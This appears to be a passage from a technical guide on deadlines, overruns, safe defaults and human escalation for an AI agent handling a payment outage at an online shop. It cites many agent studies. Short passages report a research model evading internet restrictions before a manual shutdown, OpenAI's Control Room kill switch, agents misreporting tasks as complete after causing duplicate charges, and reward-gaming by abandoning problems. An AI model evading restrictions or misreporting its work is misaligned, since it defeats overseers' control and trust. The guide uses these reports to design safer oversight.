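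These agents seem to work out the time from their records, so the shop should keep a timestamp on every tool result. But an agent that has the time won't necessarily act on it. In the TicToc conversations, timestamps did little to help models decide when to look something up again.

### Showing the time that remains

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) is the revised version of the negotiation study in which deals rose from 4% to 32%. The study tested how much a countdown changes what an agent does, and the revision adds several variants. Two copies of a model play a hiring manager and a job candidate, who have to agree on matters such as salary, holidays and a start date within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. They have no clock, and each message uses up time as if spoken at 150 words per minute.

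In the main comparison, some GPT-5.1 agents were told the limit only once, and others also saw a note such as "137 seconds left" at every turn. The two groups wrote a similar number of words and made similar offers, but for an equally good offer under the same limit, the odds of acceptance were more than six times higher with the countdown.

The agents could negotiate under a limit. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine turns, 98–100% of negotiations ended in a deal. A turn limit is easier to follow because the agent only has to count messages, not estimate how long each one takes. But it wouldn't protect the shop from a slow tool call.

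The follow-up tests tried to separate the effect of the countdown from that of a reminder. In one, agents saw the original limit again at every turn, but not the time left. In another, they had to work out the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each move. The table shows the change in the share of deals closed, in percentage points, compared with stating the limit once. Each variant has its own countdown column because the tests took place at different times and the baselines shifted.

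| Model | Repeating the limit | Countdown, same test | Tracking time themselves | Countdown, same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7.3 | +28.0 | +12.4 | +27.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | +4.4 | +20.7 | +34.0 | +22.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −2.7 | +9.0 | −2.0 | +19.0 |

Of the three approaches, only the countdown helped every model in the table. Tracking the time worked best for GPT-5.1 but slightly hurt GPT-5 mini. It did much more harm in a version without the speaking delay, where GPT-5 mini closed 21–60% of deals when it had to track the time, compared with 95–98% when it was told the limit once.

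A countdown isn't certain to work with a new model either. It produced a statistically clear improvement in five of ten model configurations. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B closed 31.3% of deals without the countdown and 31.7% with it. GPT-5 wrote so much reasoning before each message that a negotiation averaged about 2.5 messages, which left little chance for any note about the time to help.

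Overall, a plain message telling the agent to act urgently because the deadline was approaching worked better than the countdown, even though it didn't state the time left and appeared from the first turn. So GPT-5.1 had difficulty partly with adjusting its behaviour to the time left. But this test rewards agents for saying yes, and the shop's agent can do harm by deciding too soon. If constant urgency made it skip the log search, the expected loss would be 5 units higher and the shop would save only 3 units of delay.

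### Showing the tool calls that remain

A running count can also help an agent decide how much to investigate. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents a limited number of searches and page visits. Their Budget Tracker adds a short note after each tool result showing how many calls of each kind the agent has used and has left.

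With a limit of 100 calls per tool, the note raised average accuracy for all three models on all three question sets, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro made only about 14 searches on average without the note and often stopped too early. With the note and a limit of 10 calls per tool, it was about as accurate (12.8%) as it had been with a limit of 100 and no note (12.6%), and each question cost 31% less.

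Liu and colleagues then built BATS, a fuller system that uses the count to plan and check proposed answers. BATS compares each proposed answer with the conditions in the question and accepts it if every condition holds. If some conditions remain unverified, it continues the current line of search only if that line looks promising and enough calls are left. Otherwise, it tries a different line. BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the hardest set of questions from 12.6% to 24.6%. In a version that stopped at the first verified answer, removing the checking step lowered accuracy from 18.7% to 15.4%, and removing the planning step lowered it to 17.0%.

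The shop's agent could use the same rule after each check, measured in seconds instead of calls. But the Budget Tracker's note also includes an instruction to make the best use of resources, which suits questions where delay does no harm. At the shop, the note should state the deadline for deciding and that an earlier decision is better.

### Training a model to use a timer

Prompts work with any model, but a company that trains its own can also teach it to pace itself. Ma and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B in two steps. They first trained it on examples in which a larger model solved problems within various time limits while checking a timer. Then they used reinforcement learning with this reward, where T is the time limit and t is the time taken:

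- 0 if the answer is late
- f if the answer is on time but wrong
- f + r + λ sin(πt/2T) if it is on time and right

Here f is a fixed reward for finishing on time in the right format, r is the reward for accuracy, and λ sets the size of a bonus for using the available time. The bonus grows quickly at first and then levels off. Using half the time gives 71% of the bonus and using nine-tenths gives 99%, so the model gains almost nothing by working up to the last second. The researchers also varied the speed at which the model appeared to write, to prepare it for faster and slower computers.

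To test the result, they gave the model three-quarters of the time it had taken on each problem without a limit. The table shows the percentage of answers that arrived in time on two sets of math problems (AIME and MATH) and one set of science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Training | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| Timed examples | 46.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
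| Timed examples, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Timed examples, then the time-based reward | 53.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning, whose reward did not depend on the time taken, then undid much of it. The fully trained model and DeepSeek-V3.2 both checked the timer on every problem, yet DeepSeek-V3.2 finished only 33% of the AIME problems in time. Even the fully trained model was late on almost half of the problems, so it would still need a hard limit.

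A bonus for using time is the wrong incentive for the shop, which loses orders with each second of delay. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) instead penalises the model for time spent, so it learns to choose efficient actions. But *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model can avoid a penalty for overruns by giving up on unsolved problems. Its reward therefore also penalises a wrong answer that leaves time unused, and ignores deviations of up to 10%. For the shop, a trainer could subtract 0.05 units for each second of delay and 100 units for each wrong repair, to discourage both delay and haste.

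### Noticing an overrun before it happens

An agent that expects to run out of time can change its plan before it does. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models predict such overruns. They recorded runs of five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repair and a simulated warehouse. For each step of a run, they later showed the model the record up to that point and asked how much more of its budget the task would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. The budgets were mostly in tokens or turns, but the warehouse had limits on money, weeks and storage.

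The models were too optimistic. Every model underestimated its remaining need more often than it overestimated it, on every task. On runs that eventually failed, models that had used 60% of the budget still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last 20% of the budget, which for the shop's investigation would be the last 20 seconds. Models that were good at a task weren't much better at predicting their own needs.

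This seems to conflict with *AgentTime*, where forecasts were mostly too high. But those agents predicted how many minutes a task would take before they started it, while the models in *BAGEN* mostly predicted tokens or turns partway through, and the tasks were different. The direction of the error may depend on the question, so the shop should compare its agent's estimates with its own records before correcting the estimates.

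Imperfect warnings can still be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most, but 6.6% of its estimates on successful runs were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 would have saved the least, with a false alarm rate of 2.2%. The savings look surprisingly large given how late most warnings came, perhaps because a few early warnings on long runs saved a lot. On the short search runs, the savings were close to zero.

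These false-alarm rates apply to each estimate, so more frequent estimates create more chances to stop a good run. At 2.2% per estimate, ten independent estimates would give at least one false alarm in 20% of successful runs. The real figure is probably lower, since mistakes tend to occur in the same runs. A program can reduce the risk by waiting for two warnings in a row, if there is time. Estimating also takes time, which is why Lin and colleagues asked for the estimates after the runs rather than during them.

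After training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether a puzzle was still feasible with about 90% accuracy, up from 25.5%. It was worse at predicting how much more it would need, and its predicted ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time. When tested on a task they had not been trained on, models kept only 17–36% of their reward.

Ordinary software can make some of these predictions instead. In the warehouse, extrapolating from the average spending so far often predicted the final cost about as well as the models did. Software can also detect a lack of progress. In *SciExam for ENSO*, a program sends a prompt to an agent that has gone 20, 40 or 60 minutes without saving a new version of its work.

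### Setting the display and the warnings

The shop's program should add a short note with the time to every message it sends the model. At 14:00:30, for example, the program could write that 90 seconds remain for investigation, that the repair has to start within 140 seconds, and that a log search usually takes 60. The model can read this in almost no time. If the agent had to work out the times itself, writing 80 tokens of arithmetic before each of six steps would take 12 seconds at 40 tokens per second.

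Telling the agent which stage it is in can also help. *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) describes a program that shows the agent, at every turn, its current phase and the share of time left. When a phase ends, the program allows an extra 5% of the total time before it tells the agent to move on. At the shop, that would be 15 seconds, which would have to come out of the 50 seconds for reasoning. The shop's agent should get extra time for investigation only if it still has some slack.

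A model can't receive a note in the middle of a call. Reasoning at the shop often consists of a single call, so the agent may see the time only once, at the start. The engineers can tell it that it has 45 seconds and set the hard limit at 50, so that an overrun of 10% still produces an answer. They should save messages about urgency for when little time is left.

The program can use a slow tool's past durations to predict an overrun. Suppose that in rehearsals, 90 of 100 log searches finished within 70 seconds and another four took between 70 and 90 seconds. A search that starts at 14:00:30 and has to finish by 14:02:00 has 90 seconds, so its chance of finishing in time is 94%. If it is still running after 70 seconds, its chance falls to 40%, because only four of the ten searches that ran that long finished within 90 seconds.

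Whether a 40% chance of success should trigger a warning depends on how much the result would help and what else the agent could do. If the search succeeds, it would cut the expected loss by 5 units, while waiting another 20 seconds would lose at most 1 unit. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1/5, or 20%, so at 40% the agent should keep waiting if it has nothing better to do. But if a 20-second search of only the most recent logs would reliably cut the expected loss by 3 units, the threshold rises to 3/5, or 60%, and the program should warn the agent while there are still 20 seconds left to run the shorter search.

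## Deciding what happens when a stage runs over

When a stage reaches its limit, the timing program has to respond immediately. The engineers should choose the response before any alert, because asking the model what to do about an overrun takes more time.

The program can respond to an overrun in six ways. It can let the stage continue, using time left over from earlier stages. It can tell the agent to decide on the evidence it already has, drop an optional check, or switch to a faster model. If none of these will produce a good enough decision in time, it can run the safe default. If the agent has already begun to change something, the program can stop the change and undo it.

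| Stage that overruns | First response | If that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Continue with the readings available | Run the safe default if the alert itself is unreadable |
| Investigation | Use slack, or drop the unfinished check | Decide on the evidence in hand or run the safe default, whichever has the lower expected loss |
| Reasoning | Switch to a faster model | Use the choice recorded after the last check |
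| Action | Read back what the command did | Repeat the command if a repeat is harmless; otherwise stop and undo it, or call a person |
| Verification | Take a quicker measurement | Keep the repair, or run the safe default as well |

If the database's status hasn't arrived after 20 seconds, the shop's agent should record it as unknown and start its checks. The missing status is weak evidence that the database is failing, since a failing database is more likely than a healthy one to leave a request unanswered.

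An investigation that runs out of time can end in a default action even when the stakes are high. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system alerts staff to likely violations of critical security boundaries. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

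In the reasoning stage, the program has to call the faster model before the time limit. If the fast model needs up to 8 seconds, the shop's program should call it 42 seconds into the stage, so that a backup answer is ready at 50 if the slower model hasn't finished. Barazandeh and colleagues found that models tend to take longest on the decisions where their reasoning helps most, so the fast answer may be a poor substitute.

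### No reply does not mean nothing happened

Suppose the shop's agent sends the command to restart the database and gets no reply. The command may never have reached the database, the database may have restarted but its reply got lost, or the command may still be waiting in a queue and take effect later. The agent can't tell which of these happened. Sending the command again is necessary in the first case, but in the other two it would cause a second restart, and every restart cuts off payments in progress.

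In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how agents respond when a request or its reply is lost. The test used six simulated services for tasks such as publishing posts, charging cards, sending email and deploying software, and a ledger recorded how many times each action took effect.

When an action had taken effect and only the reply was missing, six leading models repeated it in 0.5% of runs. They usually read the service's records first and found the action there. When the request was still pending, the same models acted twice in 56% of runs. They typically checked the records, found nothing and sent the request again, after which both requests took effect. The rate of duplicate actions in these runs ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

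A better model can lower that rate, but Li proves that checking alone can't guarantee a rate of zero. Suppose the request is lost in one case and takes effect after a long delay in another. Until the delayed request takes effect, the agent gets the same readings in both cases. To finish the task in the first case, the agent has to resend the request at some point, say within T seconds. If the delay in the second case is longer than T, the agent resends there too, and the action happens twice.

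The agent can avoid this if it knows the longest a request can stay pending. It waits that long, plus any delay before the records update, and then reads them. Li tried this with requests that always took effect after 90 seconds. Assuming a limit of 60 seconds produced exactly the right number of actions in 43% of runs, and assuming 120 seconds did so in 99%. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, assuming a limit of one hour worked in only 84% of runs. The shop has 60 seconds for the whole action stage, so it could use this method only with systems that settle every request within a few seconds.

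Agents that chose their own waiting time did badly. All 123 that waited at least a minute before resending a request carried out the action twice. Nearly all of them were using services whose records lag behind events, and they waited for the documented lag without adding the time the request might spend in transit.

### Making a repeat harmless

An idempotency key is a label that lets a system recognise a repeated request. The sender attaches it to the first request, and the system stores it with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the system returns the stored result instead of acting again. The copies can arrive in any order because they all carry the same key.

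In another version of Li's test, every action that wasn't already safe to repeat accepted a key. Agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Each remaining duplicate came from an agent that sent its first request without a key or changed the key when retrying. Agents retried 432 times with the original key while the first request was still pending, and none of these retries caused a duplicate.

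*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) sets out how many times an action happens under each response to an overrun, when it is meant to happen once.

| Response to the timeout | Request never ran | Request still in flight | Request ran, but the records lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

By their rule, a retry is justified if the original key protects it, or if reliable evidence shows that the first request has ended without effect and can't take effect later. A search of the records that finds nothing is not enough evidence. The key has to belong to the same action with the same details, and the system must still have it stored. In their test, the system kept keys for 24 hours.

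Ordinary software should manage the keys, because a model can pick the wrong one. In one experiment, the prompt gave GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key and also mentioned an invalid one. Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models used the valid key every time.

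*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives a formula for making a key:

key = hash(agent, type of action, details, time window)

A hash always turns the same inputs into the same short code. The time window lets the agent deliberately repeat an action later. But if a retry falls into the next window, its code will differ from the original and won't prevent the action from being repeated by mistake. The shop's program should calculate the key once for each intended action and save it before sending the command.

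Some actions are harmless to repeat without a key. Servers that receive the command "install version 4.1" twice still end up with version 4.1, but if they receive "go back one version" twice, they go back two. The engineers should write the rollback command to name the version to install, and include a key in the restart command.

If a system doesn't accept keys and the records leave the outcome unclear, the agent should report the action as uncertain or call a person. Li found that leading models repeated an action less often on services without records (13%) than on services with them (28–31%). The models usually asked the simulated operator when there were no records, but otherwise trusted the records, which couldn't show a request still in progress.

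Engineers should also look for retries that are hidden from the agent. Many programming libraries resend a failed request automatically. When Li added this behaviour, the share of runs with exactly the right number of actions fell from 72% to 50%, because the library often repeated the action before any sign of a problem reached the model.

### Sorting out the record afterwards

The outcome of some actions will still be uncertain after the incident ends. Reconciliation means comparing what the agent meant to do with what each system recorded, then correcting the differences. For this, the shop's program records each action, its target and its key before it sends the command. Once payments are working, another program looks up every entry in the server logs and the payment company's records. If it finds customers whom the shop charged twice, the shop can refund them.

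The comparison has to use the systems' own records. Li found that agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had caused a duplicate, so a person who read only the report would have seen no reason to check.

### When verification times out

Suppose the rollback has finished on every server, but the monitoring system stops sending error rates. The agent knows that the command ran, but not whether payments work. It shouldn't undo the rollback, because a missing reading doesn't show that the repair failed. It should try a quicker measurement, such as a single test payment, before the 270-second limit.

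If that gives no answer either, the program has to choose between leaving the shop open and pausing new orders. Suppose that pausing a working shop loses 10 units before an engineer lifts the pause, and that leaving a broken shop open loses 60 units more than pausing it would. If q is the chance that payments are still failing, the program should pause when

60q > 10(1 − q)

which means that q has to be above 1/7, or about 14%. After both checks, the agent had a 9% chance of choosing the wrong repair, so the shop should apparently stay open.

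But the monitoring system's failure to respond may itself be evidence that payments are still failing. If it is twice as likely not to respond when payments are failing as when they are working, the odds of failure double from 9:91 to 18:91. That raises q to about 17%, so the program should pause new orders. The engineers can estimate this factor of two from old incidents and write the resulting decision into the program beforehand.

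### Stopping a change and undoing it

A common way to undo a job that stops partway is to define, for each step, a compensating action that reverses its effect. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. At the shop, the compensating action for each server is to reinstall the new release. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns against depending on a language model to reverse failed operations, so the engineers should write these actions in advance.

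*Always-On Agents* (2026) distinguishes between restoring an agent's own memory, reversing a half-finished job and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Undoing outside effects matters most, but agents can rarely do it. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, looked for public evidence of recovery features in 38 agent programs and found none that could reverse the outside effects of an agent's actions.

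The same study collected 128 reports of people using recovery features in real work. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one and 45 a failure. Of the 15 reports on features for undoing an agent's changes, one described a full recovery. One user's undo command removed a bad edit along with the user's own unsaved changes. Another's reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. Most of the reports come from pages where users report faults, so the usual success rate is probably much higher, but the reports still show which cases the shop should rehearse.

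Undoing the rollback means reinstalling the release, which takes about as long as the rollback did, so the shop should allow 60 seconds for it. If every stage takes its median time, the agent starts its repair at 108 seconds. If the rollback then overruns at 168 seconds, the agent can undo it by 228 and still have time to pause new orders. If the repair starts at 170 seconds and the rollback overruns at 230, undoing it could take until 290, and the pause might not finish by the deadline.

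### Choosing a safe default

For many agents, the natural default is to do nothing. An assistant that can't decide whether to send an email can leave it unsent. Doing nothing is a poor default when the situation gets worse by itself, as it does while the shop's payments fail. The designer should ask what would happen over the next few minutes under each possible default.

In the simulated laboratory of Barazandeh and colleagues, the default is to reject the sample. This is sensible there because accepting a bad sample loses a point and rejecting any sample loses almost nothing. It would be a worse default in a laboratory where each sample takes a week to make.

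One agent may need different defaults for different actions. If the shop's agent can't decide whether to issue a refund, it should wait, because the shop can pay it later. If it can't decide whether to move money out of a failing account, waiting could lose the money. If it can't tell whether a rollback has finished, it should send no more commands until it has read the servers' versions.

The default has to work under the conditions that made it necessary, so it should run without the model, finish quickly and be harmless to repeat. It also shouldn't depend on the part that may have failed. If the shop stores the setting that pauses orders in the database suspected of failing, the pause may fail too.

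The loss from a default also depends on when it starts. While new orders are paused, the shop's software can extend the hold on existing orders so they don't expire. Extending the holds takes up to 150 seconds and can't be done while new orders are coming in, so it works only if the pause starts within 150 seconds of the alert. But the pause lasts until an engineer repairs the fault, so a very early pause turns away more customers.

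| When the pause starts | Expected loss from then on |
|---|---|
| At the alert | 20 units |
| 60 seconds later | 16 units |
| 120 to 150 seconds later | 12 units |
| More than 150 seconds later | 80 units |

Between 120 and 150 seconds, the extra sales from pausing later roughly balance the growing risk that the job finishes too late. After 150 seconds, the shop would lose most of the held orders, which is why the default was so costly when a sub-agent failed to report by 170 seconds.

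A default can also stop being safe after it has started. Customers may accept a pause of ten minutes, but after an hour many will have bought elsewhere, and the shop can't hold their earlier orders forever. The designer should give the default its own time limit and decide what happens when it expires. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), for example, describes a system that can return to an earlier saved state when a postponed decision times out. The shop's system would usually call a person next.

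### Failing closed and failing open

Safety checks also need a default, because the checking program can fail. A system that fails closed blocks an action when the check gives no answer, and one that fails open allows it.

Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, makes engineers choose between the two. Before it accepts a change, it can send the request to an outside program for approval. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* gives a default limit of 10 seconds for the reply and encourages engineers to set a short one. If the time runs out, Kubernetes follows the failure policy the engineers chose. "Fail" rejects the change and "Ignore" lets it through, according to iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*.

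The lesson describes an outage in which a check failed closed. Kubernetes rejected every change that needed the check's approval, including the changes that would have restarted the check. A check on the shop's agent could block repairs in the same way if it ran on the servers the agent is trying to fix.

Google had a larger outage of this kind on 12 June 2025. A policy update with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and crashed Service Control, the program that checks requests against customers' quotas (Google's report, quoted in Willison 2025). Google's services then rejected outside requests, and the company recovered by bypassing the check, according to the first analysis in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. In a report on the status page of Ventrata, a customer, Google later promised to make the check fail open.

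OpenAI made the opposite choice for Control Room, a system that authorises and stops the jobs in which its research models run. If Control Room goes down, the models produce no output. The two companies face different harms. If Google's quota check wrongly lets a request through, a customer may exceed its share, but if the check blocks everyone, thousands of businesses stop working. At OpenAI, a research job can usually wait, while a dangerous one that keeps running could do serious damage.

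A designer can compare the two harms directly. Let q be the chance that the check would have found a real problem, H the harm from allowing the action in that case, and B the loss from blocking an action that was fine. Failing open is better when

qH < (1 − q)B

For the shop's mandatory check that the old software can read the current database, H is 10,000 units. If the check hasn't returned a result while the lower-loss form of the default is still available, blocking the rollback raises the expected loss from 9 to 12, so B is 3. Failing open is then better only if the chance of incompatibility is below about 0.03%. After 150 seconds, B is 71 and the threshold rises to about 0.7%. The agent can't judge chances that small, so this check should fail closed. A check on the agent's spending on its model service should fail open, since overspending by a few dollars does far less harm than leaving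 payments broken.

Failing open helps only if it takes effect before the waiting program times out. SysEleven's *custom webhooks* describes a Kubernetes setup in which the check and the program requesting the change both have a 30-second limit. When the check times out, Kubernetes would ignore the failure, but the requesting program cancels at the same moment. Giving the check a shorter limit fixes this.

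### Stopping takes time too

Decisions to stop a job don't take effect immediately. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between the decision and the end of the model's output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the model server checks with Control Room before it produces output. To cope with the number of requests, the system briefly stores recent authorisations, which causes the delay. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

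The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the instruction, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. Before Control Room existed, those steps could take much longer. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes a case from September 2026 in which a research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitoring system detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

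Stopping a model's output doesn't undo what it has already done, so other protections have to limit the harm before the stop takes effect. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes training its most advanced models with no live internet access.

Emergency switches also take time to reach every machine. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that Google had a switch ready to disable the failing part of Service Control about 25 minutes into the outage and had it in place everywhere at 40 minutes. One large region took about two hours and 40 minutes to recover.

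The shop's engineers should measure how long their own system takes to stop and subtract that time from the limit. If a rollback can stop only between groups of servers, and each group takes 12 seconds, the program has to send the stop command 12 seconds before the rollback must have stopped. A 35-second halt would exceed the 30 seconds the shop reserves for its default.

### Waiting for a late log search

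Suppose the log search that started at 14:00:30 still hasn't returned at 14:02:00, when investigation has to end. The agent has only the server comparison, so acting now has an expected loss of 14 units. The safe default, pausing new orders, has an expected loss of 12, so the program should choose it if it has to decide at once.

It could also wait 20 seconds longer, which would lose 1 unit. If the search returns in that time, the expected loss falls to 9. If it doesn't, the program can still run the default. If p is the chance that the search returns, then

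expected loss from waiting = 1 + 9p + 12(1 − p) = 13 − 3p

This is below 12 only if p is more than one third. The threshold was one fifth when the alternative was to act on the server comparison, so a good default makes waiting less attractive.

The engineers can estimate p from their rehearsals, in which six of 100 searches ran for more than 90 seconds. If three of those six finished within 110 seconds, p is about 50% and waiting has an expected loss of 11.5 units, slightly less than the default's. But with only six cases, the true value of p could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. Over that range, the expected loss from waiting goes from 0.6 units more than the default's to 1.6 units less.

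Waiting the 20 seconds reduces the time for reasoning from 50 seconds to 30, and the expected loss of 9 assumes that the agent can still decide in that time. While it waits, the agent can write down which repair it would choose for each likely search result, so that it only has to look up the repair when the result arrives.

### Capping the extensions

Suppose the program waits, and the search still hasn't returned at 14:02:20. Waiting another 20 seconds would again lose only 1 unit, so a program that reused the same formula would wait again whenever p was above one third.

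But the alternatives have changed. At 160 seconds, it will be too late for the cheaper form of the default, and the best choice without the search result will be a repair with an expected loss of 14. The expected loss from waiting is now

1 + 9p + 14(1 − p) = 15 − 5p

The program can still get 12 by running the default immediately, so a second extension is worthwhile only if p is above 60%. It is unlikely to be that high, because a search that has already taken almost twice its usual time may well have hung. A second extension would also leave only 10 seconds for reasoning.

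A third extension would last until 180 seconds and use 10 seconds of the reserve, and a sixth would last until 240 seconds. A rollback and its verification, even at their usual speeds, would then take until the 300-second deadline. Each extension would have seemed to lose 1 unit, but the six together would have left the shop no time to pause new orders if the repair failed.

The timing program, not the model, should therefore grant extensions, and it should recalculate the alternatives each time. The shop could allow a total of 20 seconds of extensions, shared among observation, investigation and reasoning, on top of any slack. Investigation should not be extended past 150 seconds, when the default becomes much more costly, and no extension should delay the start of the repair past 170 seconds. If the search finishes after its extension ends, the program should save the result for the engineers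 and continue with the response it has already started.

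## Deciding when to call a person, and what happens if nobody answers

When a stage exceeds its time limit, the shop's program can also call an engineer. Waiting for the answer makes sense only if the engineer can answer in time and is likely to decide better than the agent, and if the wait does less harm than the agent's other options.

The agent can also run the safe default, which pauses new orders, before it calls an engineer to report what it has done and ask for a lasting repair. If nobody answers, orders stay paused, and the engineer has perhaps an hour to respond before the pause itself becomes too harmful. If the agent had asked before acting, payments would keep failing until someone answered.

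A person is most likely to decide better than the agent when the agent lacks some knowledge or can't do something itself. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* describes a test in which Meta had human callers take over phone calls that its Muse agent couldn't complete. One insurance company had repeatedly hung up on the agent. A Meta vice-president reported that the human callers succeeded 95–98% of the time, more often than the agent alone. Similarly, the shop's engineer may know about a database change that isn't in any log, but reads logs far more slowly than the agent.

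### The latest useful moment to call

An answer is useful only if the agent can still carry it out, check the result and run the safe default if the repair fails. Therefore

latest call = deadline − response time − decision time − reserve

Response time runs from the call until the person is ready to work, and decision time runs from then until the answer. Suppose that an engineer takes 180 seconds to reach a computer and 120 to decide. The shop reserves 130 seconds for action, verification and the safe default, so the latest call is at

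300 − 180 − 120 − 130 = −130 seconds

The agent would have to call 130 seconds before the alert. Even an engineer already at the screen would need the question within 50 seconds of the alert, before the agent had learned much. To keep the cheaper form of the default, which has to start by 150 seconds, the engineer would need the question within 30 seconds. If the agent can't choose a good enough repair, it should run the default and then call, rather than wait for an answer.

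Now suppose that the fault is milder. Customers can pay, but the new release doesn't pass their orders to the warehouse, and the shop's software will cancel those orders 30 minutes after the alert. Few customers notice, so waiting does little harm at first. With the same response times, the latest call is at

1,800 − 180 − 120 − 130 = 1,370 seconds

That is almost 23 minutes after the alert. After that, the agent can still inform an engineer, but it shouldn't wait for a decision.

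Self-driving systems in cars also need rules for when to call a person and what to do if nobody answers. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without the driver's input. When such a system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over. For a limit known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system has to issue the demand early enough to stop the car before the exit if the driver doesn't respond.

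The system has to wait at least 10 seconds before it begins this stop, and it aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. If the car holds 130 km/h during the wait, it travels 361 metres, then another 163 metres during 9 seconds of braking. The system therefore has to ask at least 19 seconds, or about 520 metres, before the exit.

### How long people take to respond

Drivers asked to take back control of a vehicle respond within seconds, but their times vary a lot. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. In one collection of 520 takeover cases, the mean time to regain control averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a limit based on the mean leaves them too little time.

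People given too little notice may respond quickly but poorly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' notice but most safely with 7. Another study it cites found that drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. Too much notice can also be harmful, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer.

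Some requests for a person to take over come far too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations their systems couldn't handle. On average, the takeover request came only about half a second before the car left its lane.

Engineers on call need minutes to respond, because they first have to reach a computer. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical agreed response times of 5 minutes for time-critical services and 30 minutes for others. In a Google podcast, a network engineer recalls a three-minute target, the same as the shop's 180 seconds. He or she also recalls a new office where poor phone coverage and Wi-Fi made it harder to respond.

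Actual responses tend to be slower than that target. incident.io, which sells incident management software, analysed more than 100,000 incidents in *What does good incident management look like?*. A person typically wrote the first message about an incident 4–5 minutes after the first alert, and took nearly twice as long overnight. If the shop's engineer needed 270 seconds by day and 540 at night, the latest time to call about the milder fault would move from 1,370 seconds to 1,280 by day and 1,010 at night. Many responses take longer than these typical times, so the shop should use a high percentile of its own engineers' response times, as it does for the agent's stages.

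Decision time is just as uncertain. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) distinguishes the time a person takes to acknowledge a handover from the time they take to gain competent control. incident.io suggests that small and mid-sized companies aim to confirm an incident is real within 15 minutes of the alert. If the shop's engineer took 10 minutes to decide instead of two, the latest call would be at 890 seconds. Two minutes is realistic only if the agent's message contains most of what the engineer needs.

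### Whether the call is worth making

Suppose that the milder fault has left the agent with a choice between a repair with an expected loss of 14 units and the safe default, with a loss of 12. Calling an engineer costs 2 units for the interruption, and the engineer's decision leaves an expected loss of 3. If q is the chance of an answer in time, and the default runs otherwise, then

expected loss from calling = 2 + 3q + 12(1 − q) = 14 − 9q

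The expected loss from calling is below 12 units when q, the chance of an answer, is above 2/9, or about 22%. With a 60% chance of an answer, the expected loss is 8.6 units.

The calculation assumes that the default works as well after the wait as before it. If unsent orders pile up in the meantime and raise the default's loss to 20, then

expected loss from calling = 2 + 3q + 20(1 − q) = 22 − 17q

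The agent should now wait for an answer only if q is above 10/17, or about 0.59. At q = 0.6, the expected loss from waiting is 11.8 units, only slightly less than the loss from running the default at once. So even if the agent calls early enough for an answer to be useful, waiting for one may not be worthwhile.

A more general version of this rule is more than a decade old. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied strategies in which an agent gives a person control of a decision for a limited time and then takes it back. They write H(5)A for giving a human five minutes before the agent decides. With a time limit of T, the expected utility is

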